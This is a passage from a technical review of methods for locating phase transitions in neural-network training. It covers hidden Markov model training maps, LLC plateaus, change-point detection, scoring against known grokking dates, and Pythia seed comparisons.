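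The link between the norm and the speed of learning is partly true by definition, though. The runs that pass through state 2 also end up in state 3, with the same average norm as the fast runs. A run that takes longer to move between two norms is more likely to have checkpoints at intermediate values, which the HMM can assign to a separate state. The overshoot in state 5 is more interesting because a run could reach state 3 without it.

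The training recipe had more effect on the map than the task did. When Hu and colleagues added layer normalization to the modular addition network and cut the batch size from 2,048 to 256, the network learned about 30 times faster and its map became a single line of three states. When they removed batch normalization and residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer) from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, its map changed from a single line to one that forked at the start. Runs converged after an average of about 3,530 steps on one branch and 7,260 on the other.

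### Detour states and convergence time

Hu and colleagues also asked whether a run's path through the map explains its convergence time, the time when its held-out accuracy first passed a threshold (90% for modular addition). They used linear regression to predict convergence time from the fraction of checkpoints that each run spent in each state. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in convergence time that the regression accounts for. The last column gives the number of states with the best BIC when the HMM was fitted to the L2 norm alone.

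| Task | States | Does the map fork? | $R^2$ | States from L2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 6 | yes | 0.977 | 15 |
| Modular addition, stabilized | 3 | no | 0.514 | 5 |
| Sparse parity | 6 | yes | 0.961 | 13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | no | 0.094 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilized | 5 | yes | 0.905 | 15 |
| MNIST | 6 | no | 0.049 | 11 |

The regression works very well for the three tasks whose maps fork, but shows no relationship for ordinary CIFAR-100. The fractions in the five states sum to one, so the regression has four independent inputs. With 40 runs, four random inputs would give an $R^2$ of about 0.10 by chance.

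The high $R^2$ values are less impressive than they look. Hu and colleagues point out that the regression is not a forecast, because it uses the states from the whole run. The fractions of time spent in each state may also already encode the convergence time. If every run had 200 checkpoints and entered its final state exactly when it generalized, the fraction of time spent outside that state would be the convergence time divided by 200, and $R^2$ would be 1 whichever route the run took. So the result for modular addition may mostly show that state 3 begins at about the time the network generalizes. That would still be useful, since the HMM was fitted only to weight metrics, not to the loss or accuracy.

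They call a state a *detour* if some runs converge without visiting it and its regression coefficient is positive, meaning that more time in the state is associated with later convergence. States 2 and 5 are detours in modular addition. Sparse parity and the destabilized CIFAR-100 network each have one. The condition on the coefficient is weak because convergence times are positive and most of the coefficients are positive too. All five coefficients are positive in the destabilized CIFAR-100 runs, so the condition excluded no states there. The regression also doesn't show that detours cause the delay. Changing the training recipe removed the detours and sped up learning, but layer normalization could have had each effect independently.

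The HMM gave a more compact description than either of the simpler methods that Hu and colleagues tried. K-means clustering, which groups similar checkpoints while ignoring their order, used the maximum of 16 clusters on five of the six tasks. HMMs fitted to the L2 norm alone also needed more states on every task. The number of states depends on the metrics used, so it can't be a simple count of the phases in training. The CIFAR-100 runs have five states when the HMM is fitted to 14 metrics and ten when it is fitted to the L2 norm alone, partly because an extra state adds far fewer parameters when there is only one metric.

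### A steady drift cut into steps

Those CIFAR-100 runs also show that the boundaries an HMM finds don't necessarily mark phase transitions. Learning was smooth and both weight norms kept rising, yet the HMM divided all 40 runs into the same five states in the same order, and the changes of state resembled one another. The MNIST results were similar, with six states. Nothing in these results suggests that the network switched from one way of learning to another. An HMM can only represent a gradual rise as a sequence of discrete states, so it divided the rise into steps.

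The BIC can favour a model with several states even when the measurements have no phases. Suppose one measure rises in a straight line over 200 checkpoints with almost no noise. An HMM with $K$ states cuts the line into $K$ equal pieces, each with $1/K$ of the original spread. The bell curves fitted to these pieces are narrower and therefore taller, which raises the log-likelihood by about $200\ln K$. Going from two states to three adds 81, minus about 5 for the extra jump between states, which is about four times the 18.5 that the BIC requires. The BIC continues to favour extra states until there are five or six.

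If the measure were constant apart from random noise, a second state would usually add only a few units to the log-likelihood, not enough to justify it under the BIC. The criterion therefore guards against mistaking noise for phases, but it can still divide a drifting measure into phases that aren't there. Agreement between seeds doesn't rule this out, because 40 runs with the same drift will have boundaries in roughly the same places.

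Researchers can check for this by plotting the original measure across each boundary. In a sharp transition, the measure changes much faster at the boundary than within the states on either side, while in a steady drift it changes at the same rate throughout. Researchers can also change the model. Hu and colleagues suggest an autoregressive HMM, in which each measurement depends on the previous one as well as on the state. It could describe a whole straight line with one state, in which the measure rises by a fixed amount at every checkpoint.

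### Plateaus and extrema

To find the plateaus in their LLC curves, Hoogland and colleagues smoothed each curve with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting a smooth line through noisy points, and computed its slope. They placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero. Such points are easy to find at a peak or trough, where the slope changes sign. But when a curve rises, flattens and rises again, the slope may never reach zero, so they also accepted points where it was closer to zero than at neighbouring points and within a chosen tolerance of zero.

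They list four choices that can affect the result: the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether to measure the slope against the step $t$ or its logarithm. They used the logarithm because the LLC changes more slowly later in training. The two slopes are related by

$$\frac{d\lambda}{d\ln t}=t\,\frac{d\lambda}{dt}.$$

Peaks and troughs fall at the same steps on a linear or logarithmic step scale, but the choice of scale can change which periods count as plateaus. If the LLC is rising by 0.0001 per step, the logarithmic slope is 0.1 at step 1,000 and 10 at step 100,000. With a tolerance of 1, only the first would count as a plateau. Once all four choices are fixed, the procedure needs no further human judgement, but other reasonable choices could give different stages.

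The rule also produces boundaries that correspond to no known change. In a one-layer version of the language model, the LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, which added a boundary. The developments that marked the end of the first stage in the two-layer model, such as starting to use position information, all came at step 900 in this model too. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate why the LLC fell before then.

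A plateau rule and an HMM can also describe the same transition but date it differently. If a measure is flat, climbs along an S-shaped curve and is flat again, the plateau rule puts boundaries on the flat parts, before and after the climb. An HMM with two equally wide states puts a single boundary halfway up. Comparing the dates directly would make the methods seem to disagree, though neither is wrong.

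The plateau rule can miss a stage in which the measures barely change, because it treats a flat stretch as the gap between two stages. This would be a problem for the main model in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, which has one layer with two attention heads and learns to sort ten numbers between 0 and 50. At first both heads copy overlapping ranges of numbers, and later they divide the range between them. The loss and the LLC are fairly constant during the overlapping stage, so according to the paper, a rule that looks for maxima and minima would not have identified it.

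The study instead places its phase boundaries by eye, using changes in the slope of the loss and the complexity measures together with visible changes in each head's attention and copying patterns. This method uses more information, but another researcher might place the boundaries elsewhere. It also isn't task-agnostic, since recognizing the patterns requires knowing how the heads sort.

No rule for dividing a curve into phases can detect a change that doesn't affect the curve. In a version of the model with three heads, the third head switched at around step 5,900 from copying numbers to suppressing the copies made by the other two. The loss fell on lists whose numbers were closer together than in the training data, but none of the other measures, including the LLC and the loss on ordinary lists, showed the switch.

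### Change-point detection

Change-point detection is an older family of statistical methods that looks for the boundaries directly. The simplest version divides the curve into segments, replaces each segment with its average, and picks the division that minimizes

$$\sum_{j}\;\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{segment }j}(z_t-\bar z_j)^2+\beta m.$$

The double sum is the squared error within the segments, $m$ is the number of boundaries, and $\beta$ is the penalty for adding one. Without the penalty, the best division would put every checkpoint in its own segment. Even three boundaries can be placed among 200 checkpoints in about 1.3 million ways, but a standard algorithm finds the best division without trying them all.

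The penalty $\beta$ plays the same role as the penalty term in the BIC. A common choice for noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is $2\sigma^2\ln n$, which is $10.6\sigma^2$ for 200 checkpoints. Suppose the measure's level shifts by $\sigma/2$. If this happens halfway through, placing a boundary there lowers the squared error by about $12.5\sigma^2$, slightly more than the penalty. If it happens 20 checkpoints before the end, the reduction is only about $4.5\sigma^2$, and the method will usually miss the shift.

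Unlike an HMM, this method treats every segment as new. It can't identify when a run has returned to an earlier state or when two runs have passed through the same state, so it can't produce a training map. But it needs few parameters and works well on a single run.

It is also easy to adapt to drift. If a measure rises steadily over 200 checkpoints, with noise equal to 5% of the total rise, fitting an average to each segment cuts the rise into about 11 segments, the same kind of error the HMM produces. Fitting a straight line to each segment keeps the rise whole, and boundaries then mark changes in slope. Straight lines are the more sensible default for a measure such as the weight norm, which often drifts throughout training, though they would still produce false boundaries on a curve that bends gradually.

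### Fixed thresholds

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, which places the transition where a measure first passes a chosen value, such as the 90% accuracy that Hu and colleagues used to define convergence. They set each threshold slightly below the best accuracy for the task, which gave 60% for ordinary CIFAR-100 and 40% for the destabilized version. This works well for comparing finished runs, but choosing a threshold is harder when training a new network, because its best accuracy isn't known yet.

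Noise can also push a measure over a threshold. If the threshold is three standard deviations above a flat curve, each checkpoint has about a 0.13% chance of crossing it, assuming the noise is independent. Over 200 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is 24%. Requiring two crossings in a row reduces that chance to about 0.04% but delays detection by one checkpoint.

### Detecting a phase while training continues

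Most of these methods work only in retrospect. Standardizing by the average of the whole run and fitting an HMM to it both have to wait until training ends. Even the simple plateau rule requires a few later checkpoints to determine whether the slope has reached its lowest point. This is a problem for a developer who wants to intervene during training, but not for someone studying how a network learned.

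An HMM can run during training if researchers have already fitted it to earlier runs and standardize the new measurements with figures from those runs. It must then estimate the state at each checkpoint without later measurements. In the earlier example, a measurement of 0.6 followed a checkpoint that was certainly in the first state. Based on the measurements up to that point, the chance that the run has moved to the second state is 9%. The next measurement could raise that to 83% or lower it to 0.2%. Some delay is therefore unavoidable unless the change is large compared with the noise.

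*Leap+Verify* describes a system that labels phases while training is under way. Its purpose is to speed up training by predicting what the weights will be several steps later and skipping ahead if the prediction is good. Such predictions should work only when training is proceeding smoothly, so the system needs to know when that is. Every 50 steps it runs 100 fixed sentences through the network and joins the last layer's activations into one long list $a_t$. It then calculates the cosine similarity with the previous list:

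$$s_t=\frac{a_t\cdot a_{t-50}}{\lVert a_t\rVert\,\lVert a_{t-50}\rVert}.$$

A value above an upper threshold classifies training as "stable", one below a lower threshold as "chaotic", and anything in between as "transition". The calculation needs only forward passes and the previous checkpoint's activations, so it takes little enough compute to use throughout a run.

The experiments trained two language models from scratch for 2,000 steps, with five seeds each. The table shows the average number of checkpoints, out of 40, in each regime. (The first checkpoint has no label because there is nothing to compare it with.)

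| Model | Chaotic | Transition | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 1.6 | 24.0 | 13.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 25.6 | 12.4 | 1.0 |

Weight predictions provide some independent evidence that the labels are meaningful. The simplest predictor extends the straight line through the last two checkpoints. For GPT-2, its predictions five steps ahead improved the validation loss 24% of the time in the stable regime and 9% in the transition regime. But the labels don't mean the same thing in both models, since the success rate for Qwen in the transition regime was 37%. The paper also states that no predictor works in the chaotic regime, although it tested predictions only at checkpoints outside that regime.

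The thresholds are one reason for the inconsistency between the models. They came from initial runs of GPT-2, and the paper acknowledges that larger models may need different ones because their activations tend to be more similar. That similarity would make larger models look more stable, but Qwen looked much less stable, so either the real difference is larger than the table suggests or the explanation is wrong.

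*Leap+Verify* also reports that the change from the chaotic phase to the transition phase came within 50 steps of the same point in every seed, and suggests that the boundary is a property of the loss landscape. The learning-rate schedule could explain this equally well. All the runs used the same schedule, which raises the learning rate for 100 steps and then gradually lowers it. If the rate falls to zero, as is common, the weights hardly move near the end, and successive activations will be similar whatever the network has learned. Repeating the runs with a constant learning rate would separate the two explanations.

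The system labelled the regimes during training, but the weight predictions came afterwards from saved checkpoints. The experiments therefore don't show how much time the labels would save in a run that used the predictions to skip ahead.

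## How well measures recover known transitions

A boundary that appears at the same step in every seed can still be in the wrong place. In *Leap+Verify*, for example, the shared learning-rate schedule could have produced it. To test a measure, researchers need runs where independent evidence shows when the transition happened, and a rule for scoring how close the measure's estimate is. Most of these tests use modular arithmetic, and the results get worse when two transitions overlap.

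### Dating a transition by accuracy

The usual date is the first checkpoint at which held-out accuracy passes a threshold. Suppose accuracy follows an S-shaped logistic curve,

$$\text{accuracy}(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-m)/w}},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint and $w$ is the width. The climb from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4 widths. With a midpoint at step 10,000 and a width of 500 steps, the date depends on the threshold as follows:

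| Threshold | Date of the transition |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8,901 |
| 50% | 10,000 |
| 90% | 11,099 |
| 99% | 12,298 |

These dates for the same run span about 3,400 steps. Published thresholds also differ. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) uses the first step at 90% accuracy, but counts a run as having grokked only if it reaches 98% and stays there for three evaluations. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) uses a 99% threshold.

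A threshold can also be relative, such as half of a model's best accuracy on the task. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of threshold on published checkpoints of language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They tested each model on 91 simple tasks, such as making a word plural or translating it, and recorded the order in which the model passed the threshold on these tasks. For each pair of models, they calculated the rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

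| When a model counts as having learned a task | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| first reaches 50% accuracy | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.955 |
| reaches 80% for three checkpoints in a row | 0.790 | 0.599 | 0.961 |
| first reaches 50% of its own best accuracy | 0.528 | 0.085 | 0.866 |
| first reaches 80% of its own best accuracy | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.773 |

Models seem to learn tasks in much the same order under an absolute threshold, but in only a loosely similar order under a relative one. Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds give misleading dates for when weak models learn a task. For example, if the threshold is half of a model's best score, a model that never gets above 10% on a task crosses it at 5%, when it can barely do the task.

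I'd expect a second cause as well.

Liu and colleagues rank all the tasks a model never learns as tied for last. Under an absolute threshold, the rankings of two models that fail at the same hard tasks match on those tasks, even if the models learn the others in different orders. A relative threshold gives almost every task a date, because any accuracy above zero can be a model's best. Part of the 0.860 may therefore reflect which tasks the models can learn rather than when they learn them. The dates are also coarse, because each model had only about 20 checkpoints.

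### Dates from the mechanism or the task

Progress measures can place a transition much earlier than accuracy does. In Nanda and colleagues' modular addition run, these measures placed the start of circuit formation more than 8,000 steps before held-out accuracy rose. The probes that Naidu and colleagues trained on internal features also placed transitions earlier than the loss did. These estimates are the most informative, but they exist only for the few tasks whose mechanism is known.

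Another option is to choose a task with known parts and find when the network learns each one. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) does this with Alchemy, a game in which potions change the features of stones. Each round has eight stones at the corners of an imaginary cube, and each pair of opposite potions moves a stone back and forth along one direction of the cube. The potions' effects differ between rounds, so the network has to infer them from examples in its input.

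In one experiment, the researchers left out every example of one potion pair and asked the network what a potion from that pair would do. Without those examples, the cube falls into two unconnected halves of four stones each. To answer correctly, the network has to name one of the round's eight stones (event $A$), choose from the half opposite the starting stone ($B$), and pick the exact stone ($C$). Its accuracy is the product of three probabilities:

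$$P(C)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\,P(C\mid A,B).$$

Saha and colleagues plotted each factor separately and found that the network learned them at different times. The last column below shows the overall accuracy at the end of each stage, assuming the factors not yet learned are at chance.

| Epochs | What the network learns | Overall accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 100 | to name one of the round's eight stones, out of 108 possible | 12.5% |
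| 100 to 240 | to pick the exact stone, when it has the right half | 50% |
| 220 to 320 | to choose the right half | 100% |

Overall accuracy can rise while one of its factors gets worse. Between about epochs 100 and 200, the network became less likely to choose the right half because it had learned to recognize the three neighbours of the starting stone, two of which are in the wrong half. A network that chose evenly among the neighbours would choose the right half only a third of the time, down from half, but whenever it did, it would also choose the correct stone. Its overall accuracy would rise from 12.5% to 33%.

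These dates come from the structure of the task, so they don't require analysing the weights. They are still approximate readings from curves, based on three seeds and only on runs that reached near-perfect accuracy. They also mark changes in the outputs, so the internal changes could have come earlier.

### Scoring the boundaries

Suppose the known transitions are at steps 2,000 and 9,000, and a method places boundaries at 2,100, 5,000 and 9,400. To score the method, we pair each known transition with at most one boundary within a chosen tolerance, say 500 steps. The boundary at 2,100 matches the transition at 2,000 and the one at 9,400 matches the transition at 9,000, leaving the boundary at 5,000 unmatched.

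- **Precision** is the share of the method's boundaries that match a known transition, here 2/3.
- **Recall** is the share of known transitions that the method found, here 2/2 = 1.
- **F1** combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times\frac23\times1}{\frac23+1}=0.8.$$

F1 depends heavily on the tolerance. At a tolerance of 300 steps, step 9,400 no longer matches, and F1 falls to 0.4. A fixed tolerance is also proportionally stricter for later transitions. The two errors here are 100 and 400 steps, but both are about 5% of the true date. Researchers should therefore choose the tolerance before they see the results, or report scores for several tolerances.

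Precision also depends on how complete the list of known transitions is. The boundary at 5,000 counts as a mistake, but it could mark a real change that nobody has dated.

### A step counter as a control

A measure can get a respectable score without containing any information about the network. For example, the step number rises in a straight line, so an HMM with three states divides it into three equal parts. In a run of 14,000 steps with evenly spaced checkpoints, the boundaries fall at 4,667 and 9,333. The second is within 500 steps of the known transition at 9,000, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Any measure that drifts steadily through training would score about the same, so a score on this run means little unless it is above 0.5.

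A stronger control predicts when a transition will happen in one seed from when it happened in the others. Xu trained transformers on three modular arithmetic tasks at once, with three seeds per setting. The table shows when accuracy on multiplication passed 90%, and the average error when predicting that time for each seed from the mean of the other two.

| Weight decay | Dates for the three seeds | Average error of the control |
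|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17,900, 15,700 and 12,300 | 3,000 steps |
| 0.5 | 24,800, 25,900 and 24,300 | 900 steps |

With a weight decay of 0.5, the control's estimate of the transition time is within 4% of the true value on average, even though it uses no information from the network. A measure would have to be very precise to improve on this estimate. The best runs for testing measures are therefore ones whose transitions happen at widely different times.

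### Detecting a transition and warning of one

Unlike a detection in retrospect, a warning has to come before the transition, when it is still possible that the run will never have one. A fair test of warnings must therefore include runs that never grok and count the false alarms.

Wang and colleagues ran such a test on modular addition. At each step they recorded the log-probability of the right answer for 100 fixed training examples and summarized these values by 19 quantiles. Over short windows of training, they fitted a linear rule for how the quantiles change from step to step. The *residual* is the part of the quantiles' path that the rule does not reproduce. It should be small while the network changes in a regular way and large when it stops doing so. The method raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a chosen multiple of the run's own baseline.

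They tried three rules on five runs that grokked and twelve that didn't:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 5 times the baseline once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| above 10 times, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| above 20 times once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

The middle rule was fixed in advance. Six of its ten alarms were false, and the 95% interval for its median lead was 142 to 2,426 steps. On another group of seeds, the same rule produced almost no alarms and detected none of the runs that grokked.

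The paper's headline AUROC of about 0.93 is much better than the results in the table. It means that a randomly chosen grokking run has a 93% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-grokking run. The two results can't describe the same detector, because one that catches only 40% of grokking runs at a false-alarm rate of 25% can have an AUROC of at most 0.85. A likely explanation is that the AUROC uses scores that include what happened after grokking, while the table counts an alarm as a catch only if it comes before grokking. If so, the AUROC measures how well the method detects grokking, and only the table shows how well it warns of grokking in advance.

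The lead times also need careful interpretation because they are measured to the point where accuracy reaches 99%. If accuracy rose along a logistic curve with a width of 157 steps, it would already be at 10% with 1,068 steps left before that point, and anyone watching held-out accuracy would have seen it rising. The step count is also a good predictor of timing. With a weight decay of 1, grokking came at step 3,398 on average, with a standard deviation of 361, so if a run is known to grok, its transition can be predicted fairly closely from other seeds. It is harder to predict from the step count whether a run will grok at all, but Wang and colleagues report that the weight norm is a strong indicator of that.

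They present the residual only as a way to find stretches of training worth inspecting, and one experiment supports this use. When they added the same amount of noise in different windows of training, the network went about three times as far off course in high-residual windows as in low-residual ones.

Different measures may also change at different times. *Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (Billa, 2026) tracked five geometric measures in more than 120 cases where a network acquired an ability, using eight algorithmic tasks and networks with 405,000 to 85 million parameters. On hard tasks, the geometry of the representations changed before the ability appeared in 75% to 100% of cases. The LLC changed at the same time as the ability appeared and preceded it in none of 24 cases, while measures based on the Hessian changed afterwards. A later version of the paper revises some of its figures.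 On this evidence, the LLC would help date a transition but would not give advance warning of it.

Billa found that every run began with a collapse of the representations into fewer directions. A measure of their geometry will therefore change early whatever the network goes on to learn, so an early change is weak evidence of a coming transition. The measures predicted the exact timing of transitions poorly.

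### The comparison of 53 measures

Most studies test one or a few measures, and each study uses its own task and its own way of placing boundaries. *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* compares 53 measures under the same conditions. It fits a Gaussian HMM to each measure's curve and checks how well the resulting phases match the known ones.

The comparison uses ordinary modular addition and a new multilingual variant, in which each language supplies a chosen fraction of the training data. Changing the fractions controls how much consecutive transitions overlap, presumably because a network learns a language later when it sees less of it. This design suits the comparison because overlap is likely whenever a network learns several abilities in quick succession, and researchers can't adjust it in most tasks.

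Recovery got worse for all 53 measures when the transitions overlapped, and also when the HMM was given validation accuracy, which tracks performance directly. The three measures most consistently among the best were prediction entropy (how widely the network spreads its probability over the answers), PCA effective dimension (how many directions carry most of the variance in its activations) and the LLC (how degenerate the solution is).

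With 53 candidates, some will do well by luck. If two rankings were random and independent, about two measures would be in the top ten of both. But the three leading measures are computed from different things (the outputs, the representations and the loss around the current weights), so luck is a less likely explanation than if they were three versions of the same number.

Prediction entropy may have an advantage if the known transition dates come from accuracy, because both are computed from the same output probabilities. The LLC and PCA effective dimension have no direct link with accuracy, which makes their performance more surprising. All three rankings are relative, so a measure can be among the best of 53 and still misplace many boundaries, especially in the overlapping runs where every measure got worse.

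### Is the HMM the bottleneck?

The paper takes the result for validation accuracy as a hint that the HMM-based framework has limitations. Its reasoning is that accuracy follows the transitions as directly as any measure can, so if the HMM can't find them in the accuracy curve, the failure must come from the HMM.

That inference is too quick if the accuracy is an average over all the languages, because averaging can merge two transitions before the HMM sees the data. Suppose two languages contribute equally and each follows a logistic curve with the same width $w$. If the midpoints are $m_1$ and $m_2$, the pooled accuracy is

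$$a(t)=\frac12\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-m_1)/w}}+\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-m_2)/w}}\right].$$

The slope of each rise is a bump centred on its midpoint. When the bumps are close together, they add up to one wider bump. The sum has two peaks only if the midpoints are more than

$$2\ln(2+\sqrt3)\,w\approx 2.63\,w$$

apart. With a width of 500 steps, each language takes about 2,200 steps to go from 10% to 90%, and the critical gap is about 1,320 steps.

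| Gap between midpoints | Gap in widths | Peaks in the pooled slope | Dip between the peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 2 | 1 | none |
| 1,500 steps | 3 | 2 | 2% |
| 2,000 steps | 4 | 2 | 22% |
| 3,000 steps | 6 | 2 | 64% |

Noise in most real curves would hide a 2% dip, so in practice the two transitions need to be nearer four widths apart to show up separately. When they are two widths apart, the pooled accuracy takes about 2,570 steps to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with 2,200 for one language alone, so it looks like a single, slightly slow transition. Someone who knew the width in advance could still infer that there were two, but that information isn't available to any general method for placing boundaries.

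The same problem affects the other measures when researchers compute them on a mixture of languages. Entropy averaged over all inputs blends the languages just as accuracy does, and an LLC estimate uses the loss on the whole mixture.

The HMM probably also contributes to the problem. For two languages, it would need a state in which the network has learned one and not the other. When the midpoints are two widths apart, the first language is at 73% and the second at 27% halfway between them, and the difference is never larger. Even with a separate curve for each language, no checkpoint clearly matches the middle state.

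The scoring rule could add to the drop. If two known transitions are 1,000 steps apart and the method places one boundary halfway between them, that boundary is within 500 steps of both. Under one-to-one matching, it can match only one of them, so recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67.

Two experiments would help to separate these explanations. The first is to give the HMM the accuracy on each language as a separate input. If it then recovers the transitions, pooling was the main problem. Splitting the accuracy this way would keep the measure task-agnostic, since it requires knowing which language an example is in but nothing about how the network adds. The second experiment, which doesn't need a network, is to generate logistic curves with known midpoints, add noise, and compare the HMM with a method that fits two overlapping rises.

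### Two tasks in one network

A small experiment with the LLC shows the same difficulty. A student on an AI alignment course trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition and multiplication together, varying the share of addition problems between 30% and 70%. The student expected the LLC to show a separate stage for each operation. The two operations did grok at different times on separate test sets, but the LLC rose while the network overfitted and then fell only once. The decline began earlier when the mixture was more uneven, but its overall shape was similar for every mixture.

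This is weak evidence against the LLC, because the runs had large spikes in the loss and the student smoothed the curves with a rolling average, which blurs nearby transitions. Changing the mixture also changed the share of each task's possible problems that the network trained on, not just the gap between the tasks. The training set always had 16,900 problems, so if none were repeated, a 70% share of addition would cover 93% of all possible addition problems, while the remaining 30% would cover only 40% of the multiplication problems. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalized immediately when trained on 60% or more of the pairs, so there may have been little grokking on the larger task.

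Xu studied the question more systematically, using 2-layer transformers in which the tasks share every layer except the output layer. In the networks that learned addition and multiplication modulo 97, the two tasks usually grokked within 100 to 400 steps of each other. Checkpoints were saved every 100 or 200 steps, so any measure computed from them has at most four intervals in which to show the difference. Multiplication usually came first. Xu describes one exception, a run with a weight decay of 0.1 in which addition led by 100 steps, but addition leads by 866 steps in the averages for that setting, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

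A third task, $x^2+y^2$ modulo 97, spread the dates out in some runs. These are four of the fifteen:

| Weight decay | Seed | Multiplication | Sum of squares | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 42 | 17,900 | 24,800 | 30,500 |
| 1.0 | 2024 | 12,300 | 13,000 | 13,900 |
| 0.3 | 2024 | 47,800 | 47,800 | 47,800 |
| 0.1 | 2024 | 149,300 | 145,900 | 149,200 |

The transitions on the same three tasks can be thousands of steps apart or simultaneous, depending on the seed and the weight decay. The runs would therefore be a useful test of how well measures work when transitions overlap, since the accuracy on each task shows when its transition happens.

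Xu argues that the tasks don't need separate transitions inside the network. Part of the evidence is the commutator of the attention layers' query and key matrices (the difference between multiplying them in one order and in the other). In the first run in the table, the commutator peaked at step 17,600, just before multiplication grokked, and the other two tasks grokked as it fell. On this account, the shared layers reorganize once, and each task becomes solvable at a different point along the way. A measure with one peak would then describe the network correctly, even though its recall against the three accuracy dates would be only 1/3.

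It is plausible that the tasks share one transition, but the commutator isn't enough to establish this. It summarizes whole matrices, so it could miss a small circuit for addition that formed 10,000 steps after the peak. Rotating the queries and keys together would also change the commutator, even though it leaves the attention unchanged. Showing that the tasks share one transition would require deletion experiments like those Nanda and colleagues did for a single task.

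Xu also reports an early warning sign. The *commutator defect*, which measures how much the result of two training steps depends on their order, began to rise before grokking in all 42 conditions. But 27 of these conditions come from nine runs with three tasks each, and each run has only one defect curve, so there are only 24 independent cases. Any alarm raised at step 1 would also have preceded grokking every time. The defect's lead time varied widely, averaging 800 steps in the two-task networks at a weight decay of 0.5 and 68,467 steps at 0.1. In the three-task networks at 0.1, the defect rose around step 5,000 and grokking came around step 152,000, so the rise gave little idea of when grokking would come.

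Xu computed the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian separately for the addition loss and the multiplication loss, and compared the two midway through training. The task with the more negative eigenvalue grokked first in two of three seeds. Multiplication grokked first in all three, so always guessing multiplication would have been more accurate. Splitting a measure by task is easy in arithmetic, where every example is labeled with its task, but ordinary text has no such labels.

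## Phases in language-model pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. No one fully understands how the resulting network works, so there are few known transitions to test a measure against. Researchers can still check whether the same phases recur in other runs, whether different measures agree, and whether the phases coincide with changes in what the model can do. These checks are weaker than testing against a known mechanism, because a shared training recipe could also produce the agreement.

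### Syntax in masked language models

An earlier study, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Angelica Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024), did have independent dates for a transition. It examined masked language models, which fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. In these models, some attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. This structure appeared abruptly, during a steep drop in the loss, and grammatical ability followed. The researchers could therefore compare measures of complexity with two dates, one from the network's structure and one from its behaviour. They also suppressed the structure during training and found that grammatical ability depended on it.

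Hoogland and colleagues could similarly check some of their small language model's LLC stages against the formation of induction heads. The studies below cover much more of what a model learns, but they have no such structure to check against.

### Ten seeds at five sizes

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tested whether phases recur when the seed changes. They extended Pythia, the family of openly published models that Arnold and colleagues also used, by training 45 new models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Including the original run, there are ten seeds per size. Each run takes 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each. The seeds change the starting weights and the make-up of the batches, but not the learning-rate schedule.

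They made training maps in the same way as Hu and colleagues, by fitting an HMM to 14 statistics of the weights. They used five states at every size so that the maps would be comparable, and five was close to the best value under the BIC for all of them. (The paper describes standardizing the statistics across seeds for each checkpoint. Taken literally, this would remove the trend that all the seeds share, so they probably standardized over all the checkpoints together.)

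In 48 of the 50 runs, the map was a single line through the five states. The table gives the average step, in thousands, at which each change of state occurred, with the spread across seeds. The last row leaves out two unstable runs.

| Parameters | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
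| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

(The paper's text places the two middle transitions between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which contradicts these figures.)

Van der Wal and colleagues cite outside work that gives the first boundary some support. It found that several circuits, including induction heads, form in Pythia models of all sizes between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. The first boundary falls at roughly that time in the four smaller sizes, though Van der Wal and colleagues warn that this may be a coincidence. If every seed forms its circuits and changes state at about the same step, comparing seeds can't show whether the two events are connected.

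The later boundaries look less like transitions. In the 14-million-parameter model, the four states after the first boundary last 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps. An HMM would divide a steady drift in the weights into nearly equal pieces like these. State lengths vary more in the larger models. At 160 million parameters, for example, the second state lasts only 16,000 steps and the next three last about 40,000 each.

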